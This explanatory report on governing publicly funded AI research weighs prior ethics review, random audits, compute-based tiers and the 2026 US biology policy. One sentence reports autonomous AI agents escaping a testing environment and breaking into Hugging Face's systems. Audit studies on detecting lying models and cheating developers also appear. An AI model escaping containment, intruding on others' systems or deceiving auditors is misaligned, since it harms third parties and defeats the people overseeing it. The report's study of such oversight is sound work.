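Stanford (2023) said that several of its other programmes and schools were exploring the ESR and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. The Stanford Daily reported that the board had also received requests to review projects outside the formal grant process.

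There is little evidence from other universities. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, found very few first-hand accounts of how institutions had revised their ethics review, and cited the ESR as one. Their own university, Oxford, took a different approach, holding a workshop where researchers and ethics committee members agreed that the existing committees were a good basis for reviewing AI research. Participants suggested adding a list of specialist advisers, making decisions faster and repeating reviews periodically, since a team may switch to a newer AI technique after approval. Some also warned that committees might be too strict with a project merely because it used AI.

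### Extending the condition to compute and public grants

The ESR controls money, but the argument for it also applies to computing time. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI because it depends on physical machines. An operator can keep a user off a processor, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. They support public schemes such as NAIRR and expect the great majority of academic and non-profit users to do useful work. But they point to other fields where poorly supervised public funding has paid for unjustifiably risky or unethical research, and conclude that subsidised compute must also have oversight.

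This does not justify reviewing every request, since oversight could mean an audit. Sastry and colleagues note that policymakers often prefer to penalise harm after it happens. They would reserve advance controls for dangers such as catastrophes, where the damage could be too great for anyone to compensate, and would leave small-scale computing alone. On their assumptions about how fast an H100 processor works in practice, the forum team's 50,000 GPU-hours would perform about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,900 of the 10²⁶ operations at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. Their argument therefore applies much better to a very large public allocation than to the forum project.

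Gardner and colleagues propose that every call for AI research and development should include an assessment of trustworthiness, whatever the size of the project. Applicants would write a Trustworthy AI Statement justifying the use of AI. It would also explain where the data come from, who may gain or lose, how the team will test for bias, and how it will explain the system's decisions. A funder could reject an application if it had no statement or if the project seemed likely to treat groups unfairly. Grant managers would later check whether teams were keeping to their statements, with help from a board that could also hear from whistleblowers.

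British funders have set similar conditions on other subjects. Applicants to two large international development research funds had to explain how their projects would reduce gender inequality, and could lose the grant if they gave the question too little thought. Under its *Framework for research ethics*, the Economic and Social Research Council funds only organisations with ethics processes in place, and will consider stopping payments if an ethics review requires changes so large that a project no longer merits support.

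Gardner and colleagues argue that small procedural changes can have large effects, and cite orchestras that began to audition musicians behind a screen. The share of women rose from 5% to 35%. This comparison is weak, because a screen removes the information a biased judge would use, while applicants who write a statement only supply more. More direct evidence comes from Eurostars, a European programme that funds company research. ZSI's *Ethical reviews in evaluation procedures boost quality and trust* (2021) describes a report that found ethical review had improved projects and given decision-makers more confidence in the programme. But one of its three authors led the programme's work on ethics.

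Stanford HAI suggested that NSF build on the broader impacts statement that applicants already write. Applicants would also describe how their work could harm society, and reviewers would judge the potential for harm, the plan for detecting it and the team's ability to deal with it. NSF could add one or two suitable experts to an existing panel, which Stanford HAI thought might take less time than setting up a separate process.

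### Refusal and academic freedom

Most of the Stanford researchers accepted that a panel might have to refuse a project. No survey respondent disagreed more than slightly, and 11 interviewees at least somewhat supported the power to refuse, though five of them wanted teams to have a chance to improve their plans first. Engineers were warier, and one feared that concern about possible outcomes would stop people from studying the problems that most needed study.

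The founders reply that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom because researchers can look for money elsewhere. This defence weakens the argument from leverage, which depends on researchers having few alternatives. If they have none, a refusal may end the research, and this is more likely when the refusal comes from a national funder or the operator of a public supercomputer than from one institute at a rich university. The founders accept that they would have to reconsider if such reviews became widespread, and recommend that panels publish the principles they apply.

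### Does review become box-ticking?

In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that for some researchers ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise to complete before they can start. One Stanford researcher made a similar complaint about the ESR, saying that by the last of several exchanges the panel's questions "felt like busy work" that would not change the design. Applicants also have a reason to play down risks. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites studies of impact statements that avoided critical discussion of harm, possibly because authors were thinking of how reviewers would judge them.

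Bernstein and colleagues share this worry. They think the rules governing IRBs can encourage "ethical window dressing", and they see an advantage in working without such rules because they can change the ESR whenever part of it fails. They also want panellists to act as coaches, but admit that professors easily slip into acting as reviewers. When panellists asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities, the researchers explained that living near an ice sheet did not make a community's sea level more likely to change. The panel accepted this and dropped the question. The researcher who told the story said that having to invent an answer for a form would have turned the review into bureaucracy.

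The founders had also expected complaints about red tape. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Bernstein said he was surprised that every respondent was willing to repeat the process. But researchers would also be willing to repeat a painless formality, so the changes that four interviewees described are better evidence that the review was more than a formality.

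Researchers' most consistent request was for more guidance, which makes a review easier to complete but also easier to fake. The later form lists common risks, with a model principle and a model commitment for each. One model commitment is to use Stanford's "bully pulpit" to argue for privacy in papers and talks, much as the stress-sensor team had promised, and a hurried applicant could simply copy it. But examples in the instructions also alerted the chemistry team to the danger of its own tool. Whether guidance improves a review depends on whether somebody reads the answers and asks what they mean for that particular project.

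This kind of review takes time, and the ESR has so far had few projects to read. David Magnus, another founder, called scale the biggest challenge, since reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. The founders estimate that if staff or postdoctoral researchers screened the proposals first, professors would need to read only about half. If NSF did this for all of the roughly 11,000 proposals it funds each year, with two experts reading each one that passed the screening, it would still need about 11,000 expert readings a year before any team had replied. Adding an expert to each existing grant panel would take less of experts' time, but ordinary panels don't continue the discussion after giving a verdict, and much of the founders' answer to the criticism that review becomes box-ticking depends on the conversation that follows the first comments.

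## The case for auditing afterwards

The founders of Stanford's review worry most about scale. Later audits ease that problem because an auditor can examine a sample of projects without delaying the harmless majority. The auditor also tests a real dataset or model instead of a plan, and journalists and rival laboratories can do the same once a team has published its work.

Auditing a random sample of projects can show roughly how common serious faults are, but it misses most of the faulty projects. If 80 of the NAIRR pilot's 800 or so projects released something with a serious fault, a funder that audited 40 at random would find about four of them. From that, it could estimate that between 3% and 24% of all projects had faults. It would miss the other 76 or so, and their teams would take more care only if the chance of an audit worried them.

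The most forceful version of the argument comes from medicine. Pearce (2026), in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, argues that patients die while boards and regulators deliberate, and that these deaths attract less attention than deaths caused by bad treatments. He would make it easier to stop a trial that proves dangerous and harder to block one because its outcome is uncertain. His model is a Japanese law that gives patients access to promising therapies under conditional approval while researchers keep collecting data. However, much of his evidence concerns drug regulators, not ethics boards. For example, he cites a median gap of 1,004 days between American and Chinese approval of rare-disease drugs.

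Pearce's rule would let the forum project's funder suspend the team's compute if tests went badly, but not delay the grant just because a reviewer could imagine an insurer misusing the model.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can change the technology, and that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can control a technology, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

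His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but too much else depended on cars for change to be easy.

Collingridge thought better prediction would not solve the problem. He advised people to make decisions they could easily correct, so that mistakes would be quick and cheap to find and cheap to fix. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that he also recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. A funder following this advice would back many modest projects, watch them closely and expect some to go wrong.

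Collingridge's dilemma supports later audits less than their advocates sometimes suppose, because half of it is about how hard it is to correct mistakes late. If a thousand people have downloaded the forum posts before an auditor discovers that strangers can identify the authors, the funder has the knowledge it lacked at the start but has lost most of its control. Collingridge's advice favours later audits only where somebody can still correct the mistakes auditors find.

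Croy also objects that monitoring costs money, and a funder cannot decide how much to buy, or what to monitor, without some idea of what may go wrong. Nobody in 1908 would have known to measure air pollution from cars. A funder that pays for a test of dialects must already suspect that dialects are a problem. Croy answers that most cases fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a petrol car in 1908, because they had experience of similar machines. The forum model is more like the electric car, since researchers already know that software can work worse for some groups than for others.

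### Models whose uses a proposal cannot list

Reviewers can make a fair list of who might want the forum model because it has one job. That is harder when a team wants to build a general-purpose model, which can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the range of possible uses of general-purpose systems is "unusually broad", and some risks emerge suddenly. Student cheating with these systems, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. A three-year grant could easily start before such a change and end after it.

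The report calls the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the shift from narrow tools to general-purpose models. Researchers could build up evidence about predictive policing because each tool did a limited job, but no comparable evidence exists for general-purpose models. A reviewer of a proposal for such a model therefore has few earlier cases to compare it with.

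An auditor also has trouble choosing which uses to test, but can see how people have used the model. This advantage shrinks if the team publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people can run such open-weight models where nobody monitors them, and developers cannot recall them.

### An audit of 12.8 billion images

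DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset for training AI, pairs 12.8 billion images from the web with their captions. Its curators released it in April 2023 as a table of web addresses, with a program that downloads the images and by default blurs any faces a detector has marked. They warned that the data very probably included sensitive material. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) checked how well these precautions had worked.

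1. They downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million items, using the curators' default settings.
2. They ran software that reads the text inside images, after comparing several such programs on a sample of the data.
3. They ran a second program over the captions and this text to flag possible names, addresses, identity numbers and bank details, and added keyword searches.
4. They looked at the flagged items by hand, because the program often mistook random strings of digits for identity numbers, and counted only what they could confirm.
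5. They scaled up the counts. Each confirmed item in the sample stands for about 1,000 in the full dataset, give or take a margin for sampling error.

They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, some belonging to children. They estimated that the full dataset includes at least 136,000 images of CVs of people with an online presence, and that the face detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces. In one group of 139 images that showed a face beside the person's full name and their religion, race or sexual orientation, 20 were not blurred.

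A reviewer in 2022 would probably have been satisfied to read that the team planned to blur faces. Only a check of the finished dataset could show how many faces remained. A careful reviewer could still have learned from the curators' own comparison of detectors, in which the one they chose found about 91% of faces and a commercial rival found 94%. Across billions of images, missing 9% of faces leaves a great many unblurred.

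The audit's text searches covered only English, and its software misses personal details that do not follow a pattern, such as a description of somebody's illness, so Hong and colleagues present their figures as minimums. The audit also came after people had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including CommonPool and its smaller versions, 2.2 million times.

The same approach would suit the forum dataset, which is small enough for software to scan every post. Tracing authors by hand is slow, but testers would need to do it only for a sample. If a tester could trace 50 posts to their authors in a random sample of 1,000, the estimate for the full two million posts would be about 5%, or roughly 73,000 to 127,000 traceable posts.

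### What auditors need to see

Anyone can audit a public dataset, but audits of a private model depend on the access its owner allows. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much difference access makes. They trained small programs to act as auditors and varied the number of queries each could put to a model, the size of the auditing program, and its level of access. At the lowest level, the program received only the model's answers. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answers and then the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer.

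In the first experiment, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 simple models with known gaps between the groups. When the auditing program was reasonably large, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a gap that can run from 0 to 1. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain most of what the auditor needs. An auditor checking the forum model for dialect bias would therefore gain more from a large set of matched posts than from the model's weights.

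Access mattered much more in the second experiment, where the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored 0.5 however many queries they made. Access to the model's scores and activations raised the average to about 0.7.

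The third experiment tested whether auditors could tell when four large language models were lying. Auditors scored 0.92 with one layer of activations and 100 transcripts, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations. Auditors with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. A clean result on one test of honesty is therefore weak evidence about other tests. The first two experiments used toy models with five inputs, so their exact figures would not apply to real systems.

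Companies often allow much less. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

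Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors of the leading AI companies to see much more, including training processes, records of how the company uses its computers, internal safety decisions, and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance, from one where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to one where auditors can rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a company may change its system so quickly that an audit's conclusions become misleading within days or weeks, so they propose automatic monitoring and fresh reviews after major changes.

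A public funder is in a better position than these auditors because it can make access a condition of the award. The supercomputer's operator already holds the forum team's logs, and the team intends to publish its dataset and model. The funder would only have to ask for the private material, such as the original posts with their usernames and the instructions given to the students who labelled them. An audit clause in the grant requires nothing of the team until somebody uses it.

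### What prior review costs

Ethics boards have reviewed research in advance for decades, so much of the evidence about delay comes from them. The table compares Indiana University's published figures for accredited American programmes in 2022 with more recent figures from the University of Michigan's health and behavioural board (2024) and from the *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report* of Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. "Exempt" studies need only a decision that the full rules do not apply, while "expedited" ones are reviewed by a single experienced board member.

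| Median days to a decision | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited US programmes, 2022 | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| University of Michigan, fiscal 2025 | 10.5 | 33 | not given |
| Mount Sinai, 2024 | not given | 62 | 59 |

Low-risk studies do not always get a quick answer. At Mount Sinai, expedited review took slightly longer than full board review, and Michigan's median for expedited studies had been 18 days a year earlier.

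Delays grow when several boards review the same study. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* describes an observational study of patients with brain injuries. Approval took a median of 114 days, ranging from one day to 535 across centres. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, researchers submitted one study plan to 19 boards and another to 16. The median wait was 38.5 days and the longest was 130. No board objected to either plan, though some may have improved them.

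Boards also disagree about the same plan. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a study of hospital improvement through 14 American boards, of which 13 conducted their own review. Twelve boards used expedited review and two held a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 required documented consent.

American regulators responded by requiring a single board to review most federally funded studies that run at several sites. Five years after the revised rule of 2018, Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* that many expected benefits had not appeared. Many researchers and staff felt the change had moved work around or added to it, and nobody yet had the systems to test whether studies routinely started sooner. Public AI funders could create a similar problem.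 If the university's board, the grant agency and the supercomputer's operator each adopted a harm review, the forum team would answer much the same questions three times.

Some critics think the whole system is a mistake. Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan and the author of *The Censor's Hand* (2015), told Inside Higher Ed that it was "virtually a model of how to regulate badly". He also said, in the fuller answer reproduced on Chris Blattman's blog, that boards answer to nobody, work from vague principles instead of clear rules, and need not explain their decisions. In *Research Censorship on Campus*, a review of the book, Annas found his case "over-the-top and compelling".

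Critics of the boards also tell stories of needless obstruction. Astral Codex Ten retells one about Rob Knight, who wanted to rub a cotton swab on one person's skin or mouth and then on another's to see how bacteria spread. His board feared that this would give people AIDS, although he explained that skin contact cannot transmit it. Such stories show that boards can make bad errors, but not how often they do. Schneider's complaint that boards don't give reasons is more useful for designing AI reviews, because a funder can address it by publishing its criteria and decisions.

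### Safety research that needs permission

Rules meant to prevent misuse can also hold up safety researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent tests of most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, and other researchers feared lawsuits. Some chose safer topics or shared their findings only with close contacts. Companies ran access programmes for selected researchers, but applicants with friends inside the companies seemed to do better. Longpre and colleagues drew these themes partly from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so the themes show which kinds of problem occurred but not how common each was.

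One proposal is for companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. This is a form of later control because researchers would have to meet conditions on their conduct instead of getting permission before they start.

The comparison with public funding is imperfect, because a company may want to avoid embarrassing findings about its own product and a government reviewer has no product to protect. But a cautious reviewer could make a similar mistake. A request for computing time to train models to lie, in order to test lie detectors, would look more alarming than the forum team's request, though the forum project might do more harm.

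### Whether researchers would go elsewhere

Conditions on public compute might drive researchers to private machines, where no public funder could review or audit them. If commercial compute cost, say, $2 per GPU-hour, the forum team's 50,000 hours would cost $100,000, a sixth of its grant. Most academic teams would rather answer questions about ethics than pay that much. But a project that needed only 1,000 hours could avoid the questions for $2,000, and many teams might think that worth paying. So conditions would be more likely to drive away small users than large ones, unless the large users had rich sponsors.

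This argument is based on prices, not evidence of what researchers do. The nearest warning comes from Gold and Purves (2026), who propose in *Pushing the Limits* that university ethics committees review research that uses a lot of computing power, because of its environmental impact. They caution that researchers may ignore criteria they consider unrealistic and not submit their work. But they surveyed British universities' written policies, not researchers' behaviour, and did not count people who left a public scheme to avoid its conditions. A compute programme could measure the effect by asking a random half of its applicants an ethics question and comparing how many in each half withdrew.

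Audits could also drive people away. A company willing to fill in a form might rent a private machine rather than let a government auditor inspect its model. Displacement counts against any condition researchers dislike, whether it applies before or after the award.

### How supporters of prior review reply

Supporters of prior review answer that it can be light for most projects. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 61% of applications to the institutional review board were exempt, 27% were expedited and only 2% went to the full board (*IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2025). Exempt and expedited reviews took an average of 12 working days. An AI funder could sort projects the same way. Stanford's one-page statements show that the paperwork can be short.

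They also dispute how much of the delay is the reviewers' fault. In the study by Patel and colleagues, boards took 14 days on average to approve the project, but the local researchers had taken 45 days to submit it. *Evaluating the impact of delayed study startup on accrual in cancer studies* lists slow committees as one cause of late starts, alongside disputes over money and weaknesses in the study's design.

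Min-Fu Tsan, replying to Pearce, denied that any data showed that ethics review delays clinical trials, and said that the single-board rule had dealt with the old problem of multiple reviews. Pearce's *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026) gives several figures against the first claim. One is a median of 216 days to a central board's approval, but it appears to come from a trial on trauma patients who could not give consent, which is among the hardest cases a board faces. His better example is an experiment called the real-time IRB, which cut review from 63 days to 18.8. It shows that boards cause delay and that they can remove much of it without giving up prior review.

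Finally, applicants to NSF and the NAIRR pilot can already wait months for merit review, so an ethics review of 18 or even 42 days need not delay the start if the two run at the same time. This reply works well for grants and large allocations but less well for the pilot's two-week start-up requests. If the pilot reviewed those requests for harm after judging their merit, even the ten days that an American board typically takes to declare a study exempt would nearly double the wait.

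## The case for combining tiered review with random audits

Supporters of a combined approach argue that a funder can use both prior review and later audit, because it does not have to treat every project alike. It can review the few riskiest projects before releasing any resources, let the others start on a signed statement that they are low-risk, and audit a random sample of those statements afterwards. The wait for most of the NAIRR pilot's start-up requests would then remain two weeks.

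Combining the two approaches could save experts a lot of time. Suppose NSF sent only the riskiest 5% of the roughly 11,000 proposals it funds each year to two experts each and audited 5% of the rest. It would need about 520 audits and 1,100 expert readings, a tenth of the readings that a Stanford-style review of every project would take. An audit takes longer than reading a one-page statement, so the saving would be smaller than this suggests, but the other 95% of projects would start without delay.

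Random audits also help a funder check whether it is reviewing the right projects. If it looks only at projects it already suspects, it never learns what it missed among the others. If auditors found serious faults in a tenth of the projects that had started with only a signature, the funder could send more projects of that kind to reviewers the next year.

Tiered review is difficult because somebody has to sort the projects before anyone has examined them closely. In 2022, a research group in Oxford proposed sorting public AI projects by how much compute they use. The US government's 2026 rules for risky biology rely on researchers to judge what their own work might lead to.

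### Sorting projects by compute

In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford non-profit, advised the NAIRR Task Force while it was still designing the programme. They welcomed its plans for protecting private data, but thought it had paid too little attention to the AI systems researchers would build with the resource. They recommended tiered access, under which projects that received more compute would face more checks.

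A team with a small allocation would describe its planned work and sign a promise to follow NAIRR's code of conduct, and it might face no other requirement. NAIRR would spot-check whether teams were using their compute for their stated purpose.

A team with a large allocation would go through an extended review, accept rules on how its system could be published and used, and follow the risk management framework that NIST, the US standards agency, was then writing. Heim and Anderljung did not expect reviewers to foresee everything, because it is hard to predict which tasks a general model will do well. So they suggested that NAIRR require an outside audit or a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. Another option was to give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them for any flaws they found.

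They also proposed that NAIRR host especially capable models itself and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets people send queries to a model without downloading it. Researchers would get easy access to most of these models but would have to apply for any that were easy to misuse. NAIRR would also watch for suspicious activity, such as somebody generating political text in bulk. Unlike with open weights, it could still withdraw access after training.

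The Task Force's final plan did not include these tiers. Britain's AI Research Resource comes closer, since it starts applying an ethics criterion when applicants request 50,000 GPU-hours. However, its calls for proposals do not provide for outside testing of what applicants build.

### How well compute tracks risk

Heim and Anderljung give two main reasons for using compute. The first is that AI systems tend to perform better when trained with more of it, and leading systems in several fields have used a great deal. Training Google's language model PaLM, for example, took more than 64 days on thousands of chips, at an estimated cost of $9 million to $23 million. Good data also improve a system, but researchers have no agreed measure of data quality. The second reason is that a more capable system has more uses, both good and bad, so its developers need to take more care.

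A funder should not rely only on a project's purpose, because people can use a system built for one purpose for another. For example, someone could use a drug-discovery tool to design toxic substances. The developers of a general model cannot list its uses. A compute operator, by contrast, knows exactly how many computing hours it has awarded.

This measure would miss the risk in the forum project, whose compute request is tiny beside PaLM's training run. The team would probably sign the code of conduct and might get a spot check, which would find that it had trained the model it proposed. Nobody would learn that a search engine could identify the people who wrote the posts. Heim and Anderljung partly allow for such cases by suggesting stricter requirements for systems in high-risk fields such as health care. If NAIRR counted a depression score as health care, that rule would send the project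 to reviewers despite its small compute request.

A harder problem follows from their own forecast that researchers would rely more and more on pre-trained models. Adapting such a model costs far less than training one, and studying it can cost almost nothing. They estimate that one published study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 used less than $100 of compute. So a team could adapt a powerful model with a few hours of public compute and stay in the lowest tier. The operator could prevent this by also counting the compute used to train the original model. But then almost everyone who started from a large public model, including students running small experiments, would need an extended review.

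Any threshold would also need regular revision. Heim and Anderljung suggest starting from a fraction of the compute that developers use for the final training run of a leading system, a figure they often publish. The fraction would vary by field, since the best protein-folding models need much less compute than the best language models. But they also report that the compute behind leading models had been doubling about every six months. On that trend, a threshold set as a fixed fraction would rise sixteenfold in two years. A project that needed an extended review at the start could need only a signature at the end, although its system would be no less harmful.

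### From a list of germs to a judgement of risk

American policy on dangerous biology has moved away from such a simple measure. In 2012 the government told its agencies to look for dual-use research of concern in the work they funded, and in 2014 it gave universities duties too. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* describes the 2014 rules as guidelines for researchers studying any of 15 dangerous pathogens, including Ebola and avian influenza. Federally funded scientists studying them had to alert their institutions to possible dangers. Guidance in 2017 added a review of research on pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

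A policy issued in 2024 merged these three sets of rules and widened them. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that the new rules put more emphasis on risks to plants and animals and applied the closest scrutiny to research on extinct pathogens, which scientists can now recreate from their genomes.

The 2024 policy never took full effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace it within 120 days. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, told researchers to pause work that met the order's definition of dangerous research (*Implementation Update*, 2025). The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. The replacement came on 20 July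 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes its new rules as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. It gives little explanation for the change, but a list covers only the germs that officials thought of when they wrote it, and a laboratory may make an unlisted one dangerous. Under the new policy, researchers working with any germ or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment must consider whether the work might bring about one of seven outcomes that would make the agent more dangerous, and whether this could seriously damage public health, farming, the economy or another vital system.

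This covers what a list misses, but the questions are harder to answer because reviewers must predict how an experiment will affect a virus, not just check whether a laboratory works with Ebola. The public record is of limited help in judging how well reviewers make these predictions. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, urged the health department to publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of such research.

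NIH has since proposed a similar change for laboratory safety. In August 2026, *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a draft policy that would extend NIH's rules, which now centre on genetic engineering, to all biological hazards and remove red tape for low-risk research.

### One proposal's path through the 2026 policy

Suppose a university laboratory wants an NIH grant to study a virus that infects cattle. Before applying, the lead researcher must decide which category the project falls into. If it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes, and serious damage to society could follow, the government calls it dangerous gain-of-function research and will not fund it. If it "could potentially" do so, the government may fund it after a review. Any other domestic project can go ahead without that review.

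The researcher attests to this decision in writing. The university must confirm that it has checked the proposal and that the attestation is correct, and an official it has appointed certifies that the application is truthful. If the project is harmless, the attestation is negative and the paperwork ends there.

In this case the researcher thinks one experiment might change the virus in a dangerous way, so the researcher and a university committee write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits together. The committee has at least five members with relevant scientific knowledge and no personal interest in the project, and the government encourages universities to include local residents.

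NIH examines the attestations of proposals it is considering funding, much as Stanford's panel reads only those that HAI wants to support. NIH staff also look for risky work that researchers did not declare. If the cattle project is still in the running, the researcher and the committee must write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must change the experiments so that none of them becomes dangerous research, and the government states that it is not a plan for doing dangerous research safely.

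The documents then go to a single review body that serves every federal agency. Its members are to include microbiologists, doctors, ethicists, and specialists in cybersecurity and law enforcement. It should send NIH a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days if the request is urgent because of a declared emergency or national security. Ninety days is more than twice the median wait for a full ethics board review at accredited American programmes, and the university's own assessment adds to that time. The review body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

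If NIH awards the grant, the university committee checks at least once a year that the laboratory is following the plan, and NIH must approve any changes. The researcher must stop if the risk increases. If the work may have become dangerous research, the laboratory must halt at once and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours.

The duty to halt also applies to laboratories that started on a negative attestation. It is the policy's main protection against problems that nobody could have foreseen from a proposal, but it works only if the researcher notices the problem and reports it. AI projects also run into unforeseen problems. Under a similar duty, the forum team would have to stop and tell its funder if it found in its second year that strangers could trace the posts.

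A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years, and its university can face the same penalties. Grant recipients must also accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money by making false statements.

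### What a random audit of statements can catch

The review body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. It audits these because a researcher who wants to avoid a long review has a reason to say that none is needed. The government sets no minimum, however, so the body could audit none and still comply.

A rough calculation shows why the audit rate matters. Suppose a laboratory receives $200,000 a year in federal money, so a five-year ban would cost it $1 million. Suppose also that waiting 90 days for a review would cost it $50,000 in salaries for idle staff, and that an audit always exposes a false statement.

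- If the review body audits 25% of statements, a false one costs the laboratory $250,000 on average, so it does better to be honest.
- If the body audits 2%, the average cost is $20,000, so lying is cheaper than waiting.
- The two costs are equal at an audit rate of 5%, or 10% if auditors spot only half of the false statements.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory cares only about money and that the government always imposes the full ban. A lower audit rate would be enough if people would be ashamed to lie, but the government would need a higher rate if it seldom imposed the ban.

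Auditors will also find honest mistakes. A researcher who judged an experiment safe may have been wrong without lying, and an auditor who disagrees can offer only another opinion. The policy lists "deliberate" false statements as grounds for the five-year ban, but elsewhere it makes failing to recognise and report dangerous research that nobody had planned punishable by the same ban. Cautious scientists might respond by declaring every doubtful project, which would fill the review body's queue with harmless work.

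An AI funder could reduce this problem by asking researchers to sign statements of fact. For example, the forum team could state that it had searched for the wording of 1,000 posts and found the writers of fewer than ten. An auditor could repeat that search, but could not easily disprove a statement that the work posed no significant risk to society. Statements of fact would cover only the harms the funder had thought to ask about, so they would work best for common problems, such as privacy and bias.

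### Biological AI outside the gate

The 2026 U.S. policy has a large exception for work done entirely on computers, even when researchers use software "to design novel forms of biological agents". The exception does not apply when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent in the laboratory and the result would meet the definitions of dangerous or potentially dangerous research. It also excludes work involving an "entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person on a government list.

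Suppose a university team with no laboratory wins a federal grant to train a model that designs proteins. The team could probably sign a negative attestation truthfully, because the definitions cover research "with a biological agent" and it would handle none. If the review body later audited that statement, it could confirm that the team had done no laboratory work, but the policy would give it no reason to test what the model could do. If the team received only NAIRR computing time, the award rules would probably not apply, because the government defines an award as "the provision of funds". If the university received federal life-science funding, it would still have to check the project against the definitions.

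There are good reasons to start review only when work moves into the laboratory. A design on a computer cannot infect anybody, and the physical step is easy to identify. Reviewing every computational project would delay much harmless biology. The government also wants more of this research. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), biotechnology is a priority of the government's Genesis Mission, a programme launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI.

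However, the line protects the public only if whoever builds the design has to go through the same review. A team that publishes a model can't know whether a user's laboratory will have federal money or follow American rules. Elsewhere, the policy calls for researchers to consider informational risks and counts an "information hazard" as a possible harm to society. Stanford's review of the toxicity model shows how checking computational work can help. That project concerned chemicals, but the researchers found the danger because of a question about misuse on a form they filled in before they had built anything.

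The government has two other safeguards for biological AI. The first is a group from several agencies that OSTP will convene to monitor developments where AI meets biology, but the policy sets no deadline for the group and gives it no power to stop projects. The second applies when somebody orders the genetic material needed to make a design. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, NIH told its grant-holders in November 2026 that from July 2027 they must buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy.

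Screening orders would catch designs from any source, including models no funder reviewed, but NIH's rule binds only people who spend federal money. Nextgov reports that technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening mandatory. They warned that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach.

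### A gate without reviewers

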